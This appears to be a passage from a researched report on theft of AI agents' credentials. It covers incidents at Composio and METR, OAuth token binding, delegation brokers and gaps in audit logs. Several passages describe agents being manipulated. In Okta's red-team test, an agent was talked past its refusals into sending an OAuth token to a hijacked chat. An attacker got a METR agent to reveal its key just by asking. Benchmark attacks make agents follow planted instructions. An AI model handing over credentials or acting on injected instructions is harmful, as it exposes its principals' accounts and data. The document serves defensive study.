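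Composio itself detected the attacker but has not published what alerted it. It told affected customers to check their GitHub activity between 1:05 and 9:15 a.m. Pacific time on 21 May. This window of about eight hours is much shorter than the misuse of Drift's tokens, but its length does not show how much the attacker did with the connections. While its investigation continued, Composio declined to describe what data the attacker had seen. It published the attacker's network addresses so that customers could search for them in the outside services' logs. It also had to explain that a key that kept appearing in some customers' accounts came from a known bug, not the attacker.

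Composio's customers learned about the breach in stages. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) reports that Composio told Hyperagent late on 21 May that the breach had affected GitHub tokens belonging to some of Hyperagent's customers. According to Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation*, Composio first indicated that Hatz was not affected, but late on 23 May it advised all its customers to replace their API keys and reset every connected account. Hatz then switched off all its Composio connections. People whose GitHub tokens leaked depended on Composio to inform the company whose service they used, and on that company to inform them.

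By Composio's account, the break-in started with the monitoring tool, and the attacker later used stolen Gmail tokens of some employees to enter other internal systems. Better control of OAuth grants alone would therefore not have prevented the initial entry. Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain*, written by someone whose company sells protection for Google accounts, argues that in both this breach and Vercel's, a stolen OAuth token opened the way to email and then to other systems. That description fits Vercel's breach well, but it fits only the later stage of Composio's.

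### A model key without a bill

The theft from METR, a research organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, was simpler and lasted longer (METR, 2026). In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server that held a METR API key for publicly available models. METR was the principal, and the service was the model developer's system, which accepted requests under METR's account. A flaw in the researcher's application silently switched off its login check and left the application open to the internet for several days.

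The attacker found the application and got an agent to reveal its key by asking for it. The design that Kasselman and colleagues describe is meant to prevent this. The attacker then used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits. METR did not lose that money because the developer had given it the credits for free. METR believes that the attacker accessed no sensitive information.

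METR says it took so long to notice the theft partly because its evaluations regularly use large amounts of model output, so high usage did not seem suspicious. Its staff were used to odd error messages about usage limits, many of them spurious, and not all users of its internal dashboard could see data on requests that had hit those limits. There was also no bill to check and no way to set a spending limit on the key. METR eventually realised that the increase in usage did not come from any evaluation and traced it to the researcher's server.

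A paid account makes this kind of theft harder to overlook. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, reports that three developers in Mexico, whose key was allegedly stolen in February, faced charges of about $82,000 after two days. They normally spent about $180 a month on AI services. The figures come from one of the developers' Reddit posts, so they are less reliable than METR's. If they are right, the thief spent about $41,000 a day, compared with roughly $29,000 a day at METR over a period ten times as long.

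In another incident in May, someone outside METR warned it that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to gain access to advanced AI models. The hackers probed its public systems and tried to obtain OAuth tokens and phish its staff. During the same period, an independent researcher reported a flaw that could have let an outsider read unpublished data. METR found no evidence that the attackers had discovered this flaw or reached any non-public data.

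### Okta's test of a captured account

No theft involving the captured instruction channel described in Section 2 is as well documented, but Okta, a company that sells login and identity systems, has tested the idea. IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through messaging services. The testers ran the agent on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gave it full access to a computer, including the user's stored passwords. They then assumed that an attacker had taken over the user's Telegram account.

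The agent could refuse risky actions, but the testers persuaded it that the user understood and accepted the risks. After several more steps, including a reset that left the agent with no knowledge of what it had done, it sent an OAuth token into the chat. In this scenario, an attacker who controlled the agent's instructions gained a copy of a credential that would keep working without the agent. Any record of the exchange would have shown the user's account making the requests and the user's agent carrying them out.

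This experiment showed that a model's refusals can fail to protect a credential the model can access. It was a single test on an agent with unusually wide access, and the article gives no success rate for such attempts. Jeremy Kirk, a director of threat intelligence at Okta, said that an attacker has to work "long and slow".

### Theft on a larger scale

Google and Amazon have both described operations that collect credentials in bulk. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) states that Google reported one such case on 8 September 2026, in which an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then used a group of AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* adds that the agents worked from inside those systems, so their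 requests came from legitimate network addresses. Defenders therefore cannot rely on seeing an unfamiliar address, which was the clearest sign in the Drift case.

Google separately found an exposed server that criminals were using to manage more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including API keys for cloud platforms and AI services. We cannot tell from this figure how many of the secrets still worked or how many belonged to agents, and one victim can account for many secrets. Google also saw more people buying and selling access to AI accounts during 2026, and the average advertised price per account more than doubled.

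Amazon's evidence comes from decoys, systems that imitate real services to observe attackers. Moses, writing on Amazon's security blog, reports that from 3 October to 5 November 2026 these decoys captured requests from AI agents running on Artex, an open-source tool for testing computer security. The requests included the agents' working memory, with records of what they had been doing. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* recounts that in the largest campaign, agents took keys from exposed AI applications, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. The agents then used the stolen keys to pay for the model use they needed to find more keys.

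Cybernews reports that the campaign started on the first date and was disrupted on the second. Amazon's summary gives the dates only as the period when its decoys captured the requests, so the thefts may have begun earlier or continued afterwards. The agents' records list hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautions that the attackers did not necessarily breach them all. Other warnings about Artex add less new information than their number suggests. An FBI alert, for example, summarises 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents.

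### What the cases have in common

| Incident | Whose grant it was | What the credential allowed | Known length of misuse | Who noticed, and by what sign | What the logs held or lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | each company that linked Drift to its accounts | reading customer records and, in a few cases, email | at least 8 to 18 August 2025 | Salesloft and Salesforce, from unusual Drift activity | queries under Drift's account, from unfamiliar addresses |
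| Vercel | one employee | access to that employee's Google account | unknown | unknown | reads of customers' settings, some of which Vercel traced only later |
| Composio | users of products built on the platform | access to outside accounts, mostly on GitHub | about eight hours on 21 May 2026 | Composio, from a sign it has not published | the attacker's addresses, but no proof of which API keys the attacker took |
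| METR | METR | use of public AI models | three weeks, beginning in March 2026 | METR, from usage that matched no evaluation | high usage that looked like normal work |

In all four incidents, the thief got the credential from somewhere other than the service that accepted it. Drift, Context.ai and Composio held tokens for other people, and METR's key was on a researcher's personal server. The services accepted the credentials because they were valid. The principals had little chance to see the theft itself and could only have noticed what the thief did afterwards. In the Drift and Composio cases, many of them first heard of it from a supplier.

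Attackers also tended to use stolen credentials to reach others. The Drift attacker searched customer records for more credentials, the Vercel attacker read settings that could contain them, and the Composio attacker used employees' mail tokens to get further into its systems. METR, however, found no compromise beyond its one key. Where thefts did spread, the first public accounts understated them, and Salesloft, Vercel and Composio all had to widen their warnings within days. Figures from the first announcement of such a theft are therefore best treated as provisional.

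These similarities come from a biased sample, because it contains only thefts that somebody noticed and made public. The Drift attacker exported data from many companies at once, and METR's thief used an enormous amount of model output. Someone who copied one agent's token and read a few files a week might never appear in a list like this. The known lengths of misuse are biased too. A theft that has continued unnoticed for a year cannot appear in the table, so the typical theft may last longer than these examples suggest.

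There is some reason to think many thefts go unnoticed. Vercel found the apparently unrelated compromises among its customers only because it was investigating its own compromise. In a survey by the security vendor Material Security, published in a contributed article in The Hacker News, 45 per cent of organisations did nothing to monitor OAuth grants at scale and another 33 per cent relied on manual checks. Material sells a product for monitoring these grants, so the exact percentages warrant caution.

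Decoy credentials provide evidence of theft without relying on a victim to notice it. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) describes thieves who took decoy credentials and tried them on an AI model within seconds. A rule attached to the credentials denied every request, but each attempt left a log entry. The thieves may have wanted free use of the model or been checking what else the credentials could open. Decoys mostly attract people who search for exposed keys automatically. Researchers can use them to measure how quickly such thieves act, but not how often someone takes a token from a company like Drift, where the token is in daily use and its requests look like ordinary work.

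## Why do services accept a stolen credential, and which designs make them refuse it?

A service can check a credential thoroughly and still learn nothing about who sent it. The bookkeeping firm's bank can make six checks on an access token, and a copied token passes all of them:

| The bank checks | How it does so | Why a thief's copy passes |
|---|---|---|
| signature | verifies it with the authorisation server's public key | the copy contains the same signature |
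| issuer | compares "iss" with the server it trusts | the same server issued the token |
| audience | compares "aud" with its own address | the thief sends the token to the same bank |
| expiry | compares "exp" with the clock | the thief uses the token within the hour |
| scope | compares "scope" with the request | the thief asks only for permitted operations |
| revocation status | asks the authorisation server whether the token is still active | nobody has reported the theft |

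Kasselman and colleagues require a service to consider the agent's and the principal's identifiers when it decides whether to allow a request, but a thief who copies the token copies these identifiers too, and would also copy any other fields added to it.

This weakness comes from a deliberate division of work in OAuth. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, explain that the service relies on the authorisation server to authenticate the client. The bookkeeping agent proves its identity to the authorisation server whenever it collects a new token, about once an hour, but never has to prove it to the bank.

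The audience check limits what a dishonest or hacked service can do with a token that an agent has shown it. The service could try the token elsewhere, but if the token is valid only at a bank, for example, other services will refuse it. However, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) notes that many organisations have found audience limits too cumbersome to use.

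Static API keys, like the one stolen from METR, give a service even less to check. Kasselman and colleagues consider them unsuitable for agents, partly because they usually last a long time and are hard to replace.

### Binding a token to a private key

A service can refuse a copied token if the sender must also prove possession of something that was not copied. Sender-constrained tokens use a cryptographic key pair for this. The agent signs data with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

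Mutual TLS builds this proof into the connection. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and normally only the server has to prove its identity. With mutual TLS the agent does so as well:

1. The agent connects to the authorisation server and presents a certificate containing its public key. It signs data from the opening exchange, which proves that it holds the private key.
2. The authorisation server calculates a hash of the certificate, a short fingerprint that practically no other certificate shares. It puts the hash into the access token and signs the token.
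3. The agent connects to the bank with the same certificate, proves again that it holds the private key, and sends the token.
4. The bank compares the hash of the certificate with the hash in the token, and rejects the request if they differ.

A thief who has only the token can't complete these steps. If the thief presents a different certificate, its hash won't match the one in the token. The thief could present a copy of the agent's own certificate, which isn't secret, but couldn't produce the signature. Changing the hash in the token would invalidate the authorisation server's signature.

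The bank does not need to know who issued the certificate. Campbell and colleagues point out that a service can use the check purely as proof of possession, meaning proof that the sender holds the same key as the party that obtained the token.

Mutual TLS is awkward in some networks. The bank has to request the certificate while the connection is opening, before it sees the token, so it must know in advance which connections need one. Many organisations also place a proxy or load balancer in front of their services. The agent's secure connection ends there, so the proxy or load balancer must pass the certificate details safely to the service. Campbell and colleagues leave the method to each organisation.

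DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, puts the proof in the request instead, so it can pass through intermediaries. The agent creates a key pair and sends the public key, with a signed proof, when it asks for a token. The authorisation server puts a hash of that public key into the token. For every later request, the agent signs a new proof that covers the following:

- the type of request, such as reading data or submitting it
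- the web address, without any search terms attached to it
- the time and a unique identifier
- a hash of the access token
- an unpredictable value supplied by the server (a "nonce"), if the server requires one

The bank verifies the proof's signature and checks that the proof is recent, matches both the request and the token, and was signed with the key bound to the token. A thief with only the token cannot produce such a proof.

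A thief who captures a proof along with the token can do slightly more, but only with the same type of request at the same address. Fett and colleagues recommend that servers accept a proof for only seconds or minutes, and the server can also record each proof's identifier and refuse repeats. But the signature does not cover the body of the request. A proof for the agent's payment order contains neither the payee nor the amount, so an attacker who intercepted it before it reached the bank could attach it to a different payment. Encrypting the connection normally prevents this, and designers can add further details to the proof.

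These protections work only if the service enforces them. A service that doesn't support DPoP will probably ignore the key's hash and accept the token as a bearer token, according to Fett and colleagues. A service that supports both bearer and DPoP-bound tokens must refuse a bound token that arrives without a proof, because otherwise a thief could leave the proof out.

Refresh tokens are often better protected than access tokens. An agent with its own login at the authorisation server, like the bookkeeping agent, has to authenticate there whenever it uses its refresh token, so a thief who copied only that token could not use it. For programs without their own login, DPoP binds the refresh token to the program's key. Even where the services have not adopted DPoP, a thief who copies both tokens can then use only the access token, and only until it expires.

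### When the attacker has more than the token

Binding a token to a key moves the problem to the key. A private key is harder to steal than a bearer token, because the agent never sends it to anyone, but an attacker may still obtain it or find a way to use it:

| What the attacker has | Does a sender-constrained token work for the attacker? |
|---|---|
| a copy of the token | no |
| the token and a copy of the private key | yes, from anywhere |
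| control of the agent's computer, with a key that cannot be copied | yes, while the computer is online and the attacker can make it sign |
| control of the agent's instructions | yes, because the agent signs the requests itself |

Organisations can keep the key in hardware that signs data without releasing the key, and Kasselman and colleagues recommend this where such hardware is available. An attacker who has broken into the agent's computer can then use the key only through that computer.

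But with DPoP, an attacker who controls the agent's software can prepare for losing access by creating proofs dated in the future and taking them away, because the software chooses the time written into each proof. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who makes proofs on a work computer and uses them later on another machine, out of reach of the bank's audit controls. The server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a fresh nonce that it issued. Without nonces, proofs prepared for the bank's platform work only until the access token expires, because each contains that token's hash.

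Binding might have changed the incidents in Section 3. METR's thief got a key from an application that was open to the internet for several days, then used it for three weeks. If the credential had worked only with a private key that the thief could not copy, the misuse would probably have ended when the application was closed to the internet. The Drift attacker was inside Drift's cloud environment for a long time. Binding could have made the attack harder by forcing the attacker to send every request through Drift's own systems. But those requests would then have come from Drift's usual network addresses, so customers would not have seen the sign they were told to look for.

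Binding does nothing about a hijacked agent, which signs the attacker's payment order with its own key.

### A test that assumes the model is under attack

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that an attacker controls everything an agent's model produces. They argue that a system is secure only if the agent still cannot exceed the authority delegated to it. A stolen credential must also be useless elsewhere, and every action must be traceable. They consider four threats:

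- **Misuse:** an attacker manipulates an agent into using its legitimate authority for the attacker's ends. Security researchers call such an agent a "confused deputy".
- **Theft:** an attacker copies a token and uses it from somewhere else.
- **Escalation:** planted text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task does not need.
- **Sub-agent compromise:** an attacker takes over a sub-agent that holds more authority than its task requires.

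From these they derive eight requirements. The last column shows how they rate the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools:

| Requirement | Threats it addresses | Does MCP provide it by default? |
|---|---|---|
| a verifiable chain back to a person's grant | misuse, sub-agent compromise | partly |
| authority that can only shrink at each delegation | misuse, escalation, sub-agent compromise | no |
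| tokens bound to one running program | theft | partly |
| short-lived credentials | theft, escalation | yes |
| automatic replacement of keys | theft | partly |
| revocation that quickly reaches every checkpoint | misuse, sub-agent compromise | partly |
| a complete, tamper-evident log | all four, through detection | no |
| decisions made by software outside the model | all four | partly |

Dantuluri and Sundi consider the last requirement essential. If the model decides what is allowed, whoever controls the model also controls the permissions.

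They assessed MCP by reading its July 2026 specification. They also examined three frameworks for building agents. For LangGraph, they ran a real workflow in which a script replaced the model and requested forbidden actions, and for CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code that runs tools. They found that none of the three frameworks provides any of the eight requirements by default, so none prevents any of the four threats unless developers add their own controls. MCP partly prevents token theft, because each token works at only one server, but it does not prevent the other threats.

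The finding about the frameworks is plausible, and Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the three is presented as an authorisation system. They also cite separate work by Mellafe Zuvic, who reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph. Dantuluri and Sundi's ratings for MCP are less certain, because they rate the same specification differently on key replacement, revocation and logging in a second table, and they invite readers to question individual ratings. Actual MCP servers may also be less secure than the specification. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, which they cite, covered 7,973 live servers and found that over 40 per cent offered tools without authentication.

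No existing standard meets all eight requirements. Dantuluri and Sundi judge that mutual TLS and DPoP each meet only one, token binding. They therefore combined several techniques in a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. Each agent has a workload identity, a credential that identifies one running program. When an agent delegates a task, the broker issues a new token bound to the recipient's identity, which expires soon and permits only that task. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token's signature, whether it has been revoked, who is presenting it and what it permits.

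The broker stopped all four threats, while a comparison system stopped none. The comparison system gave every agent the same broad bearer token and let the model judge its own actions. It had none of the eight protections, so it was certain to fail. Eleven further attacks on the broker's design also failed, including attempts to forge a token, remove a token's limits and delegate a token that belonged to another agent.

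The broker also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. This shows that it checks signatures properly, but is little evidence that it would stop a determined attacker. Guessing a valid signature is practically impossible in any sound design, so an attacker is more likely to steal a valid token than to forge one.

The last test measured how much an attacker could do after taking over a sub-agent in an environment with 8,100 combinations of tool and resource. Across 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, the attacker could use all 8,100 every time with the broad bearer token, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker, exactly those in the sub-agent's task. The ratio depends on the size of the simulated environment, so the more useful finding is that the attacker's reach under the broker depends on the task and does not grow with the environment.

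The results call for caution, partly because the tests used a synthetic environment and no live model. The researchers have not connected the broker to any of the frameworks they criticise, and they have not released its code, so others cannot readily repeat the tests. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles. The broker checks only which tool an agent uses on which resource. It could stop a hijacked bookkeeping agent from using the mail system, but it would not stop a payment to the wrong company unless the token also limited the payees.

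As the researchers expected, one attack succeeded: a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity. Dantuluri and Sundi treat this limit as an assumption of the design rather than a flaw, which is fair because every sender-constrained token has it. The broker can therefore be no more reliable than the system that verifies each program's identity.

### Limiting what any holder can do

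Since binding can fail, designers also try to make each credential less useful to a thief. Transaction tokens do this inside a service. A bank's platform may consist of many small programs that pass a request along. If they also pass along the agent's access token, it may end up in a log file or crash report. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token for one tied to a single transaction. A thief who found the new token could not use it to raise the amount or order a second payment.

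Similarly, *DelegateGuard* lets an agent pass on only part of its own authority to another agent. In the contract example from Section 2, the formatting agent may only transform the text and return it to the user. The software refuses to create a grant that adds an outside address, without waiting for the formatting agent to try using that address.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested whether an attacker could do harm while mostly staying within such grants. Of 26 attacks, 18 leaked data when there were no restrictions, and three did so under either *DelegateGuard* or a simple list of permitted destinations. In ten other cases, an agent either acted after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. *DelegateGuard* blocked all ten of these actions, none of which the list stopped.

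The three leaks came from a task in which an agent reviews code and posts comments that outsiders can read. The proof mentioned in Section 2 covers this kind of permitted destination. The same task produced all nine remaining leaks in the 90-run study described in Section 2. When the researchers tried three more tasks with publicly visible outputs, 36 of 84 attacks leaked data. A monitor that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak in the original 26 attacks, but it also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

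The result also depends on whoever writes the grant. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside address to the grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, even though the software enforced the grant correctly.

Checking actions one at a time misses harmful combinations, such as reading confidential files and then emailing them to a stranger. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a system that remembers what an agent has already done in a session and refuses certain combinations. It defines a scope as S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the set of permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, D the permitted classes of data and X the forbidden combinations of actions. When one agent delegates to another, the system combines the first agent's scope with the scope allowed for the second agent's role:

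S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The second agent gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes, but all the prohibitions that appear in either. If the bookkeeping agent may read invoices and make payments, and the second agent's role allows payments and email, the second agent may only make payments. Agents also share a budget for potential damage, which delegation cannot increase. Muruaga proves from these rules that the damage an agent can do never grows along a delegation chain.

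A second proof covers outcomes that require a combination of actions. Suppose every forbidden outcome requires some pair of actions, and the list X contains at least one such pair for each outcome. The system can then prevent these outcomes by checking the session's history and refusing any request that would complete a listed pair. This works only if the list is complete and the system handles requests one at a time. In one benchmark, removing a single pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from 0 to 39.9 per cent.

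To test the system without relying on a model's good judgement, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action directly after an agent's first legitimate step. This is less artificial than it may seem. In a public competition that he cites, all 13 leading models followed planted instructions at least occasionally. Across 609 combinations of task and attack, the results were:

| Attack | Success without the system | Success with the system |
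|---|---|---|
| sending data or money out | 75 to 100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In 14, the attacker's action was the same type as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event, so the system could not tell them apart. The other four succeeded because nobody had forbidden combining reading and deleting.

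The system is much worse at stopping attacks that need only one permitted action. In another benchmark, it let through 60.4 per cent of 510 such attacks, though it blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. An attacker can also read a file in one session and send it in the next, because the system starts a new history for each session.

Across 949 combinations of task and attack, these protections reduced the share of users' tasks that agents completed by 13.9 percentage points under the strictest settings, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of the refused actions. Muruaga also wrote the restrictions for each benchmark and designed the more elaborate attacks. An organisation would have to write its own restrictions, and may not foresee its attackers as well as someone who has access to the benchmark.

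Rules about combinations of actions help more against hijacked agents than against thieves. A hijacked agent that has read the firm's invoices still has to send them out, and the system can block that step. A thief who uses a copied token directly at the bank receives the invoices on their own computer, with no further step to block. The system can intervene only if the bank refuses requests that do not come through the system.

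Narrowing a token's permissions limits what a thief can do with it, but anything the thief does is still unauthorised because the grant names someone else as the holder. If the agent's token could only read nine particular invoices and pay the paper merchant once, a thief who copied it could no longer download 9,000 files or empty the account. But the theft might be harder to recognise afterwards, since almost anything the thief could do with it would be something the agent was about to do anyway.

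## Why may the audit record never show that control changed hands?

An event enters a log only if a participant carries it out or notices it, and then reports it. When the firm's manager approves the bookkeeping agent, the authorisation server handles the approval and can log it. When the agent pays a supplier, the agent and the bank both take part, so either can log the payment. But when a thief copies the agent's credential, the only participant is the thief, who has good reason not to report it. The agent still has the original credential and goes on working, so nothing goes missing.

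Copying the credential may leave a trace where the agent kept it. If the thief took it from a server, that server may have logged an unfamiliar login or the opening of a file. Such an entry shows only that someone got into the server, not that they can now act as the agent. The bank never sees the entry because the bank does not run the server.

Once the thief starts using the credential, the bank logs the thief's requests under the agent's name. The bank observes that a request arrived at a certain time, from a certain network address, with a token issued to the bookkeeping agent. If its log entry reads "bookkeeping agent, read invoice 4,117", the bank has added the inference from Section 2 that whatever arrives with the token comes from the agent. This inference is false during a theft. The details the bank observed are still accurate, but an entry that contains only the agent's name leaves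 them out.

### Four types of audit record

Kühlewind and Birkholz make the most detailed proposal for recording what agents do under delegated authority. Their draft is an individual submission to the IETF and has no official standing. They write that a typical log contains entries such as "payment executed", with no link to what the user wanted or who approved it. In one example, a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without linked records, the user cannot tell which of the three agents went wrong.

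Kühlewind and Birkholz want every participant to record its own behaviour, and they propose four types of record:

| Type of record | What it covers | Example from the bookkeeping firm |
|---|---|---|
| interaction | instructions, replies, approvals and refusals | the manager gives the agent the supplier list |
| action | requests to other systems, at the point where they take effect | the agent pays the paper merchant 1,200 euros |
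| delegation | who passes authority to whom, and within what limits | the agent hands its payment runs to a second agent |
| authorisation transition | changes in what an agent may do | the manager approves the agent's access |

An action record would include the actor, the party it acts for, the operation, the delegation chain, the scope and a reference to the interaction that prompted the action. The service writes its own record from the request it received, so an agent could not hide or misreport a request it had made. But the service ties this record to the agent's credential, so it takes the actor's name from that credential.

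The authorisation transition records matter most when a credential is stolen. The draft lists five kinds of change: an initial grant, an extra approval for a particular step, a narrowing of scope when one token is exchanged for another, revocation, and expiry. Each record would contain the old state, the new state, the trigger and the party responsible. An auditor can replay the records in order to reconstruct what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

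The draft's list of five changes does not include compromise. The first version, published in May 2026 as *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, lists the same five as the current version from September. None of the five happens when somebody copies a credential, so a replay would show an authorisation in force throughout the theft. This conclusion is an inference from the draft's text.

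A compromise entry would be easy to add, because the draft leaves the exact format to later work and already has a field for the trigger. Writing the entry in time would be hard, because the thief causes the change and nobody else can report it until they know about it. The entry would therefore help people investigate a theft they had already discovered, but it could not alert them to an undiscovered one.

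### Twenty-one days of theft

Suppose that on day 12 of the firm's 90-day arrangement, the thief uses a backup of the agent's server to copy the refresh token and the secret the agent uses to log in to the authorisation server. An access token alone would be useful for an hour at most, but with both of these the thief can collect new access tokens just as the agent does. The thief reads 400 invoices a day, while the agent continues to read about 30 a day for its work. On the morning of day 33, before the thief has started that day's reading, a supplier complains that a competitor knows its prices. The firm investigates and revokes the credential.

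| Day | What happened | Who was in control | What the bank logged | State of the authorisation record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the manager approved the agent's access | the agent | the approval | initial grant to the agent |
| 2 to 11 | the agent read 30 invoices a day | the agent | 30 reads a day by the agent | in force, no new entry |
| 12 | the thief copied the refresh token and the login secret | the agent and, from now on, the thief | nothing about the copying | in force, no new entry |
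| 12 to 32 | the thief read 400 invoices a day and the agent read 30 | the thief for 400 reads, the agent for 30 | 430 reads a day by the agent | in force, no new entry |
| 33 | the firm noticed the theft and revoked the credential | nobody, once the revocation took effect | the revocation | revoked on day 33 |

From day 12 to day 32, the bank logged 9,030 reads as the bookkeeping agent's, but the thief made 8,400 of them, about 93 per cent. If the authorisation server also logged each renewal of the access token, the thief's renewals would look like the agent's, because the thief used the agent's login.

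The authorisation record in the last column is accurate, because the agent was entitled to do its work until the firm withdrew its authority on day 33. The error arises only when someone uses the record to judge the thief's reads, since it covers only what the agent was allowed to do.

In the draft, an auditor checks whether the recorded behaviour matched both the authorisation in force and the user's intent. Each of the thief's reads passes the authorisation check because the scope covers any number of invoices. The intent check might flag the reads if the firm had given the agent precise instructions for each day. But the firm told it to read invoices and pay approved suppliers for 90 days, and 430 reads a day are not obviously inconsistent with that.

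Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample access token could even make the thief's reads look as if the manager had prompted them. It contains an identifier for the whole workflow and a reference to the interaction that started it. Anyone who copies the token also copies both, and the authorisation server could put them into any new token it issued to the thief. An auditor who followed them would arrive at the manager's genuine instructions. The sample is only illustrative, so a final standard might avoid this problem.

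Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft does assume better credentials than the bookkeeping firm uses. It requires each agent's credential to be bound to a private key and rules out bearer tokens. With such a credential, the timeline would apply only if the thief had also copied the key or worked through the agent's own computer.

The larger difficulty is that Kühlewind and Birkholz treat the agent as the suspect, and design the records so that an auditor does not have to trust it. If someone steals the agent's credential, the agent may have behaved perfectly, and the suspect is the person acting in its name, who keeps no records.

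### Wrong names in the log

The bookkeeping agent at least has its own name in the bank's log. If it ran on an API key shared with other programs, the log would contain only the name of the key or the account, and the firm could not have told its programs apart even before the theft. If the agent used the manager's login, the log would show the manager reading 430 invoices a day, and the firm might suspect the manager before it considered the agent or a thief.

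Section 1 reported that 45.6 per cent of organisations run agents on shared API keys and 21.9 per cent treat agents as independent identities. Otsuka and colleagues took both figures from *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a survey by Gravitee, which sells API management software. They present the organisations outside the 21.9 per cent as relying on either shared keys or credentials inherited from people. That follows only if every organisation gave a single answer, and many organisations handle different agents in different ways.

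A Cloud Security Alliance survey shows the overlap. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports the following answers to a question about which identity an agent uses when it acts:

| Identity the agent uses | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| an application or workload identity | 52% |
| a shared or generic service account | 43% |
| a dedicated identity of its own | 36% |
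| a human user's identity | 31% |
| unsure | 12% |

The answers add up to 174 per cent, so many organisations must have given more than one. The 43 per cent for shared accounts is close to Gravitee's 45.6 per cent for shared keys, although the two surveys cover slightly different things. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 security executives, found a much lower share, with 21 per cent of organisations using shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions to govern what agents can access. All three surveys have a commercial interest behind them, since Okta and Baron's sponsor Aembit sell identity systems. They support the view that shared identities are common, but they don't establish an exact percentage.

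Baron also reports that only 32 per cent of organisations can very clearly distinguish their agents' actions from people's. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), describes the other 68 per cent as unable to distinguish the two clearly. That overstates the result, because the 68 per cent include every answer short of "very clearly".

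In the same survey, 69 per cent agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever initiated it, though only 25 per cent agreed strongly. Such tracing may work for ordinary actions and still fail after a theft. If the bookkeeping firm traced one of the thief's reads from the name in the bank's log, it would easily reach its own agent and the manager's approval rather than the thief. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), commissioned by the identity company Strata, 84 per cent doubted that they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access controls.

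### Requests that bypass the agent's platform

A firm may supervise its agent by reading the log of the platform the agent runs on. This log can record everything that happens on the platform and still omit the whole theft, because the thief sends requests straight to the bank. On day 20, the platform's log would contain the agent's 30 reads, while the bank's log would contain 430.

A hijacked agent leaves better evidence on the platform. It makes its requests through its usual software, so the log can contain both the requests and the planted text that led to them.

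Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, tested how a bypass affects an otherwise sound record. In his design, agents cannot act on outside systems themselves. They send proposals to a central service, which checks each one against current policies, facts and permissions. If the service accepts a proposal, it records the decision in a ledger and sends the command itself. The ledger is a complete history of what the agents caused as long as every action goes through the service, a condition Salas calls "complete mediation".

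He ran the same workload under three conditions. In each, the central service accepted and sent 18 commands. In the control condition, these were the only commands that the outside system carried out. In the other two, the test also used a direct credential to send eight further commands past the central service, so the outside system carried out 26:

| Condition | Entries in the ledger | Actions carried out | Bypasses found |
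|---|---|---|---|
| no bypass, with comparison | 18 | 18 | none, and no false alarms |
| bypass, without comparison | 18 | 26 | 0 of 8 |
| bypass, with comparison | 18 | 26 | 8 of 8 |

The comparison in the table is between the ledger and a separate journal kept by the outside system. Without that comparison, Salas could reconstruct a consistent history from the ledger, with no sign that all eight direct actions were missing. With it, a program found each bypass 61 to 130 milliseconds after it happened.

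Even at that speed, the program found each bypass only after it had taken effect. A bank might still be able to stop or reverse a payment it had just sent, but it can't take back an invoice that a thief has already read. Salas therefore treats sending protected data to an outsider as an action in its own right whenever nobody can undo the disclosure.

The test was small and favourable to detection. Salas ran all the services on one computer, used recorded proposals from a language model, placed the eight bypasses himself, and built the outside journal to be complete. Finding all eight shows that the comparison works when the other side has recorded everything, but not how often real services do so. Salas notes that the method still assumes a complete record, which is now the journal. An action missing from both sets of records would have gone undetected.

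The bookkeeping firm could make the same comparison between its platform's log and the bank's, if it could get hold of the bank's.

### Records in several hands

The evidence of a theft is usually spread across organisations. The firm knows what it told the agent to do, the company that runs the agent's platform has records of the agent's own requests, and the bank has records of every request that arrived with the token. None of them can recognise the theft on day 20 from its own records alone, because each set looks normal, or at least explicable, until someone compares it with another.

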